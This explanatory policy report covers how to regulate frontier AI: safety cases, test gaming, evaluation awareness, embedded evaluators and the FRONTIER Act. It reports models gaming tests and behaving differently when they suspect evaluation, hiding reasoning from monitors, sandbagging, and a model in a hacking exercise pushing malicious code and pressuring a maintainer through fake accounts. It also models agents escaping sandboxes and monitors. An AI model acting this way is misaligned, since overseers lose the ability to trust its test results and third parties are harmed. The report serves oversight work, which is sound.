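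That shift could be bad for alignment. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. If a cap on pretraining leads developers to do more reinforcement learning with badly designed rewards, models might be less capable than without the cap, but also less trustworthy. Lorica adds that developers could use the wait to find better training methods, so capabilities might jump when the limit rises.

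Different companies' scores are also difficult to compare. Mowshowitz points out that loss depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a page equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. The second will have a 25 percent higher loss per token. A regulator can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but it still needs to test every model on the same unseen text. Mowshowitz thinks the measure is useful even without comparisons between companies, because it shows how fast each company's models are improving.

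Perplexity also depends on a model's confidence. A model that answers 85 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, but is always 99 percent confident, has a perplexity of about 2.0. A less accurate model that answers 80 percent correctly and is always 80 percent confident has a lower perplexity, about 1.65, because perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, in general, lower perplexity does not always identify the more accurate model.

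A capability limit is especially easy to game because a developer can comply by getting a worse score. For example, a developer could leave the kind of text used in the test out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. Regulators could make this harder by also testing the finished model's capabilities. 极客慢生活 reports that Kaplan wants any system for pacing AI to account for not only a model's loss but also the finished model's overall ability and its tendency to evade monitoring.

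### Making a safety case

A developer writing a safety case can use all of these measurements, but has to explain how they support its conclusion. Suppose the safety case claims that an AI agent will escape and do serious harm in fewer than one in a million uses. Confirming this directly would take about 3 million tests without a failure. But the developer could argue that the agent would have to try to escape, get out of its sandbox, and avoid a monitor. If each of these happens less than 1 time in 100 when the agent gets the chance, the combined rate is below one in a million. Supporting the claim this way would take only about 300 tests of each step without a failure, or 900 in total.

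Aircraft engineers combine the failure rates of parts this way, but the method works only if the steps are independent. An agent clever enough to get out of a sandbox may also be good at hiding from a monitor. A monitor that catches 99 percent of ordinary misbehavior in tests might still miss half of the agents that get out. The combined rate could then be as high as 1 in 20,000, or 50 undetected escapes a day at a million uses a day. A good reviewer would therefore ask the developer to test the monitor on agents that have escaped the sandbox.

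A safety case can also become weaker after the regulator accepts it. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's main method of monitoring is to read the reasoning a model writes while it works. OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models are better at controlling their written reasoning and can do more without it. A safety case that depended on this monitoring for one model might fail for the next, even if every document remained accurate.

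Pachocki wants developers to keep building safety cases for more capable systems and governments to turn voluntary frameworks into widely mandated "safety bars". Outside auditors, national agencies or international bodies could enforce these bars. A regulator enforcing them would need experts who could find a false assumption like the one about the monitor.

The law could make those experts' work easier by settling parts of the case in advance. It could set the highest acceptable risk, require particular tests of the sandbox and monitor, and state when the developer must stop using the model and submit a new case. For example, the regulator could regularly plant simulated misbehavior in the developer's systems and withdraw its acceptance of the case if the monitor missed more than 1 percent of it. The developer could still choose its own safeguards.

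## Can test results be trusted when developers and models can adapt to the tests?

Test results can mislead a regulator in two ways. A developer willing to cut corners can adjust a model or the testing to get a better score. A model can also behave differently when it recognizes a test, which can mislead even a developer that is doing its best.

### How a developer can improve a score

Suppose a model deceives its overseers in 20 percent of a regulator's published scenarios. The developer trains it on those scenarios, and the rate falls to 1 percent. This could be real progress, because training on examples of bad behavior is a normal way to reduce it. To find out, the regulator needs to test the model on scenarios the developer has never seen. A rate of 2 percent on the new scenarios would mean the model has mostly learned to be honest, while a rate of 15 percent would mean it has mostly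 learned to behave honestly in the published ones.

Outsiders can rarely make this comparison. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether their training only taught the models to game those tests.

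Commercial rankings provide clearer evidence. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4. Meta then publicized the second-place ranking of a version it had tuned for conversation. TechCrunch reported that the version people could download ranked 32nd. No law depended on this ranking, but a company that needed a good score to release a model would have at least as much reason to pick its best result.

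A developer can get around a strict limit by submitting only its best result. If the law allows deception in 1 percent of scenarios, a model that deceives in 1.5 percent has about a 12 percent chance of passing a test of 1,000 scenarios by luck. If the developer tests ten nearly identical versions and submits the best result, the chance rises to about 70 percent. Stopping the test early also helps the developer, because the same model has a 56 percent chance of being within the limit after only 100 scenarios. A regulator can prevent both by fixing the number of scenarios in advance and requiring developers to report every run.

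A developer benefits from a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, so it has an incentive to give testers little time or poor tools. An inspector can count the days of testing, but needs expertise to judge whether the testers made a serious effort.

Training for high scores may also encourage models to pay attention to who is grading them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' requests as reinforcement learning progressed.

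### How often models suspect a test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen example of real use about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

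Other researchers count how often a model raises the possibility, without being prompted, that it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model did so in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The two tests were different, so the figures don't measure a trend. But OpenAI has found that its newer models detect tests more often, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

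The 96 percent figure counts cases where the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than concluding that it was in one. The figure also doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from ordinary work. If a model raised the possibility just as often while helping customers, it couldn't use that suspicion to behave well only in tests. To measure this, AISI would need the same count from real use.

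A model may suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. If a future model mentions tests less often, it may suspect them just as often but write less of its reasoning down.

### Whether suspicion changes behavior

The best evidence on whether models adapt to tests comes from experiments that vary a model's suspicion that it is being tested but keep the situation the same. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. The researchers also altered the models' written reasoning to add or remove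 the idea of being tested. Models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of a test than when they were not, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing tests.

In a related experiment on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns that it associated with the model recognizing a test, and the model misbehaved more in some cases. Both experiments show that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect its behavior, but neither measures how large the effect is in ordinary use.

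It is still unclear how much of the progress in 2026 was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two organizations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training improved or because the models recognized that they were being tested.

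There is less evidence that models deliberately do badly on capability tests. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarizes AISI's finding that models can sometimes do this when prompted. At that time, AISI had found no evidence of models trying it without being prompted.

A test can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model suspects it is being tested more often in tests than in real use. For example, a model might misbehave in 1 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test scenarios, it will misbehave in about 1.4 percent of them. If it suspects a test in only 20 percent of comparable real situations, it will misbehave in 8.2 percent of those, about six times the rate in the test.

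Suspicion can also accompany worse behavior. In a July 2026 hacking exercise, AISI had Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

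*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behavior in a test just because the model wrote that nothing was real. The paper recommends treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model suspects that it is being tested.

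### What gaming does to each kind of rule

A rule that only requires developers to run tests gives them little reason to game the results, because a bad score has no direct consequences. But a developer can comply by running tests that reveal almost nothing. For example, a developer that has to run 1,000 scenarios complies by running them all, even if its model suspects it is being tested in 960 of them.

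The regulator could ask for separate results from the other 40 scenarios. Even if the model passed them all, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7 percent. The developer would have to run about 7,500 scenarios to get 300 without suspicion, enough to support a limit of 1 percent. Those 300 might also be unrepresentative, since a model may be less suspicious when it has no tempting opportunity to misbehave.

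Developers have much more reason to game a test when they must pass it to release a model. In the earlier two-developer game, a penalty of more than $4 billion deterred developers from rushing because rushing raised their chance of failing from 10 to 60 percent. If a developer that rushes can game the test and cut its chance of failing to 15 percent, rushing adds only 5 percentage points to the risk, and the penalty has to exceed $40 billion to deter it. A regulator might therefore get more from making the test harder to game than from raising the penalty.

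Under a management-based rule, a developer may be able to choose an easy test or set a generous threshold, so it has less need to cheat. The rule can still help address models that adapt to tests. A developer's plan could commit it to measuring how often models suspect they are being tested, investigating whether they then behave differently, and delaying release if it can't determine whether they do.

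A court judging whether a developer took reasonable care may look at its tests, so good scores could help a careless developer defend itself, even though liability for harm doesn't depend on a test score.

### Secret tests and realistic tests

A regulator can keep its test scenarios secret and replace them regularly. This makes it harder for developers to train models specifically for the test, though a developer that runs the model on its own computers may see the scenarios during testing. New scenarios also make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, but the regulator can reduce this problem by testing both on the new set.

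Keeping tests secret does less to stop a model from recognizing them, because an unfamiliar scenario can still look artificial. More realistic tests may help, but they can be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents in its July incident had internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. These precautions make sense, but a testing agency may have to accept less realistic tests to protect outsiders.

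### Evidence from real use

Evaluators who have records of real use don't need to imitate it convincingly in a test. Road measurements exposed Volkswagen's cheating for the same reason. For AI, the records need to cover use inside the company as well as by customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures. For example, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests or answers.

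But a person or a monitor has to spot misbehavior in the records. AISI used an automated monitor to count cheating in its evaluations and warned that the results were lower bounds because the monitor could miss cases. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of one model's misbehavior and 40 percent of the next model's. If both models misbehave equally often, the second will look safer because the monitor will catch half as many cases.

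Adaptation to tests is a growing problem. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A regulator relying on real-use data should therefore test the monitors too.

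Incident reports have a similar weakness, since a company can report only what it finds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude might have reached the internet during a hacking test. The search found three break-ins to outside systems but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic noticed those transcripts only while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as serious.

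If a law fined developers for every incident they reported, a company that searched 481 million transcripts could pay more than one that hardly looked. A better law would penalize late or missing reports and let outsiders check how thoroughly each company searched.

### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first placement, of METR, on October 15. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff got company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team.

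OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, which examines the quality of alignment tests; and Goodfire, which analyzes what happens inside models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give many of the arrangement's terms.

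| Placement | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
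| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for six people over four months | Two reports; statements by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, including at least one used only internally, and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | One report, with no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
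| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such placements, that it expected to deepen them, and that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees.

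The limit on Transluce's report matters most for judging whether models behave well before release, because Transluce will examine an internal-only model but can't publish the results. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside management, will get the full findings, but the public and other governments may not see them. The terms let Transluce disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research can also explain how such limits affected its work, so readers can at least tell where the evidence is incomplete.

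An outside evaluator working inside a company can look for problems that test scores would not reveal. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehavior that existing tests and monitors may have missed, and will choose what to investigate within the agreed access. Preparing for an outside evaluator can also help. Anthropic came across its fourth break-in while collecting material for METR.

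However, OpenAI and Anthropic both chose their evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, and Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. These terms remove one reason for leniency, but evaluators might still worry that they won't be invited back if they are critical. A government could reduce that worry by licensing evaluators and assigning them to companies itself.

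### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Its previous report had called it very low. The argument combined eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The limitations Anthropic listed included the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believed.

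METR's review came out on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". They did not have the access that METR later received. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

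Knowing why the risk is low is more useful than a simple yes or no. If the main reason is the model's limited capabilities, the conclusion might not hold for a more capable model, even if Anthropic trained and monitored it in the same way. The review also let METR compare the public evidence with examples Anthropic had withheld. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

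But a reviewer who only reads a company's report can't confirm that it is complete or find misbehavior that the company's own tests missed. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the company's review. In May, METR (2026) published a harsher judgment, finding that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Still, when a company can veto a review, readers can't assume that every critical review will be published.

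Greater access led to a more specific disagreement in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic had publicly put the speedup at less than a factor of 2, but said in its private report that a larger speedup was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

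A law that relied on such reviews would have to specify how sure the reviewer must be. In October, Anthropic would have passed if the law required only that an outside expert's best guess be that the risk was low, but not if it required the expert to rule out dangerous misalignment with confidence.

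## How would the proposed US federal laws combine minimum rules and outcome standards?

The most detailed federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require outside reviews of the largest developers and give the reviewers a legal test to apply. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The bill would require certain steps from every frontier developer and, for the largest, would add a judgment of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

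No federal law of this kind was in force on December 5, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the act as H.R. 9925. It had gone to two House committees, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. The competing proposals were still drafts and outlines. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

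### Three tiers of developer

The act uses California's threshold of 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model. It then sorts developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
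| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, and report risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

The incident rule is broader than California's. A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report many of the more than 80 incidents it described to California's investigators, but the act doesn't define "loss of control", so lawyers could dispute whether each incident qualifies.

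The middle tier resembles Illinois's law, since the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. But the act would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the minimum. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and would review them every year. The requirements could, for example, forbid the very loose limits on deception that the state laws allow. But an Under Secretary who disliked regulation could write requirements that add almost nothing to the act's list of topics.

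King supports the bill but sees two gaps in its coverage. A company enters a higher tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending figure. A research company that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would be in the lowest tier, with no framework, auditor or verifier, even if it was using a dangerous model internally. King would require a company to exceed only one of the two figures. The second gap is that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient.

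### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

A very large developer would have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.

The report is an adequacy assessment, in which the verifier must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The act defines these as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

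Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $200 billion a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause is a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the pandemic would cost $100 trillion. The model passes if its chance of causing the pandemic is below 0.2 percent a year. But one expert might estimate the chance at 0.02 percent and another at 2 percent, so the result could depend on which expert the verifier believes.

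The test also sets no upper limit on risk. On the same assumptions, an accident that kills about 50 people costs $500 million, so the model could cause nearly 400 such accidents a year and still pass. By comparison, Britain's suggested limit for a major industrial site is one such accident in 5,000 years. Any sensible verifier would reject a model that killed 20,000 people a year, but the act's definition would give it no grounds to do so.

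A model can also pass the federal test when a cheap safeguard would make it much safer. Suppose the annual chance of the pandemic is 0.1 percent, and better monitoring would halve that chance for $50 million, preventing $50 billion in expected harm each year. A duty of reasonable care would almost certainly require the monitoring, as would Britain's rule that offshore operators reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The federal test would not require it, because the model's benefits already exceed the risk.

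The act does not specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those that models already on sale can't provide. If a safer model already on sale could provide $190 billion of the $200 billion in benefits, counting only the other $10 billion would lower the acceptable chance of a pandemic from 0.2 to 0.01 percent. The verifier also has to ignore smaller disasters, because the act, like SB 53, counts only single incidents above a set size. Ten accidents that each killed 40 people would not count as catastrophic risk.

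King rightly praises the act for leaving technical standards out of the statute, because criteria that suit today's models may be useless for later ones. But someone still has to turn the test into criteria a verifier can apply. The Under Secretary could do this in the minimum requirements for assessments, perhaps by using the comparison of benefits and risks only to choose capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk limits in a similar way.

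### What happens after a failing assessment

Suppose a verifier finds that a developer's monitoring misses too many attempts by AI agents to escape, and recommends fixing the monitoring before the next release. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The verifier then has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary that opinion and publish a redacted copy of the assessment.

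The act does not list a fine for failing the test or rejecting the recommendation. The fines on very large developers, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply to procedural failures such as not hiring a verifier or denying it access. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap, but breaking those rules isn't on the list of violations that carry fines. A developer might therefore be able to publish a failing assessment and release the model anyway. This would be legally risky, since anyone the model later harmed could use the assessment as evidence of negligence.

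The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to 10 years in prison. In the two-developer game, haste was worth $2 billion to a developer, while ignoring an order for 60 days would cost at most $600 million in civil penalties. The threat of prison or a court injunction would therefore probably deter a developer more than the fines would.

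It is unclear how often the Secretary could use this power. The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a large enough disaster. A Secretary could argue that a dangerous model presents such a risk as soon as it exists, even if the disaster might be years away. The courts might accept that, which would give the Secretary a general power to block unsafe models. If they instead took "imminent" in its everyday sense, to mean that the disaster is about to happen, many models that failed the verifier's test could stay on the market.

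### The release restraints of June 2026

Federal officials have already restrained releases without any such law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the Trump administration dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, until Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April. In early June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that President Trump had just signed an executive order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The restraints ARI described, on Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, came the same month.

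This kind of discretion has advantages, since officials can act within days and may know about threats they cannot discuss in public. But without a published standard, a developer can't tell in advance what test result or safeguard would satisfy the officials, and outsiders can't judge whether they treat rival developers alike. Unequal treatment would matter a lot in a race, because restraining one developer helps its rivals. A company that sells to the government or fears new regulation may also feel unable to refuse a request that has no legal force.

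The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could challenge in court any other restriction that officials imposed for that reason. This rule would give developers a written procedure, a hearing and a deadline. But officials could avoid it by giving a different reason, and a developer that didn't want to anger them might never sue.

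### Would developers choose a lenient verifier?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023. In King's summary, the government sets the objectives and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve them. The FRONTIER Act has a similar structure. Each prospective verifier proposes its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every part of its plan adequate before granting a license. But the act's verifiers can only assess and recommend, so they are closer to auditors than to regulators.

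Competition among verifiers improves safety only if it rewards accurate assessments. Under the July bill, each developer chooses its verifier. King expects competition to produce good work, because no developer wants a verifier that is slow, incompetent or expensive. He may be right, but a developer that cuts corners on safety also wants speed and low prices. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal.

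The main protection against this is the threat of losing the license. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out not to meet the act's test. The verifier can keep its license if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. So a verifier has a good reason to report every weakness it finds.

However, this threat works poorly when there are few developers. Suppose a verifier has *n* equally valuable clients and would certainly lose one by writing a strict report. Being strict would cost it 1/*n* of its business. Being lenient would keep the client, but with probability *q* the Under Secretary would find out and revoke its license, and it would lose all of its business. Leniency is more profitable if *q* is less than 1/*n*. A verifier with 100 clients would be strict if it saw more than a 1 percent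 chance of losing its license, but one with two clients would need to see more than a 50 percent chance. Very few companies would qualify as very large developers, so most verifiers would be closer to the second case.

The Under Secretary could raise *q* by ordering additional assessments to check a verifier's findings, but this would take money and experts. *Great American AI Act*, the bill's June predecessor, would have given the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. According to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government scale. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the July bill for giving the new Under Secretary nearly all the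 work without comparable funding or hiring powers.

Lawsuits would put little added pressure on verifiers. The act protects them from claims over a catastrophe unless the victim was killed or seriously injured and the plaintiff proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier would therefore risk little beyond its license, though some protection is reasonable because no small firm could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

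In November, Trahan revised the proposal so that the government would assign verifiers to developers. Her November 19 announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presented a summary of the updated act, with the full text still to come. This change answers the objection, because a developer couldn't drop a verifier for being strict. The Gujarat reform, however, combined assignment with fixed fees from a central fund and repeat checks. Even an assigned verifier would have a reason to please the developer if it negotiated its fee with the developer or hoped to sell it other services. The government would also have to replace bad verifiers itself, since developers couldn't.

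Congress may not need private verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, with about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A government assessor would not need clients, but an administration could pressure it more easily than a private one.

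Private verification would take a while to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable license was issued. If that license came six months after the rules, the first required report might not arrive until two and a half years after enactment.

### Other proposals in Congress

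Senate negotiators have considered a draft bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Reuters report. The draft would also give the government more power over releases by letting it block certain models it judged unsafe, though developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

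This duty of care resembles the one that California's legislators dropped, but the power to block releases would let the government act before anyone was hurt. That power might also cover a model that fails the FRONTIER Act's test without presenting an imminent risk. The negotiators had published no text by September 14 and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the tests, which could determine how effective the power to block releases would be. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized another proposal that would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its testing deadline, because the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test models.

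Senator Maria Cantwell's *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give federal agencies six months to create and publish a hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require specific safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the AI companies, an arrangement modeled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants.

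A hazard scale would prevent corner-cutting better than the FRONTIER Act's test, if the agencies could write a good one. Two developers with equally dangerous models would need the same safeguards, and neither could release sooner by using a more optimistic estimate of its model's benefits. But biosafety levels rely on long experience with how particular germs spread and what contains them, and nobody has comparable knowledge about loss of control. The first version of the scale might therefore include precise rules for protecting model weights but only vague ones for safeguards against a deceptive model.

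Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations opened a September letter to the Senate with similar demands. They asked for mandatory standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. ARI's list of principles proposes a procedure for restricting or pausing models, which would apply when a developer violates the standards or a model poses substantial risks to public safety. These demands specify who should decide but not what level of safety to require, so Cantwell's scale could satisfy them.

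| | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Congress sets the test, and the Under Secretary adds minimum requirements | A licensed verifier that the developer chooses | Recommendations and publication, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
| Senate draft | Congress sets a duty of care, and the government judges which models are unsafe | Undecided in September | The government can block the release, subject to challenge in court |
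| Cantwell's framework | Federal agencies, through a hazard scale | Independent examiners inside the company | Penalties or other consequences, including for hiding known risks |
| ARI's demands | The government | Mandatory independent evaluators | A defined procedure to restrict or pause the model |
| Restraints of June 2026 | Officials, without publishing it | Officials | An informal limit or a request to delay |

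The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline, but not a bill, on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Should states be able to require more?

Congress also has to decide whether a federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed or displace their laws completely. The FRONTIER Act would displace state laws in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and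 enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general laws, so it could probably continue.

The June draft went much further and would have displaced state laws on AI development in general, though only for three years. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. Bullock called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought the preemption made it do more harm than good. The sponsors then narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of consultation. According to Capitol Releases, the new bill was endorsed by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft. However, the July text has no expiry date, so the narrower preemption is permanent.

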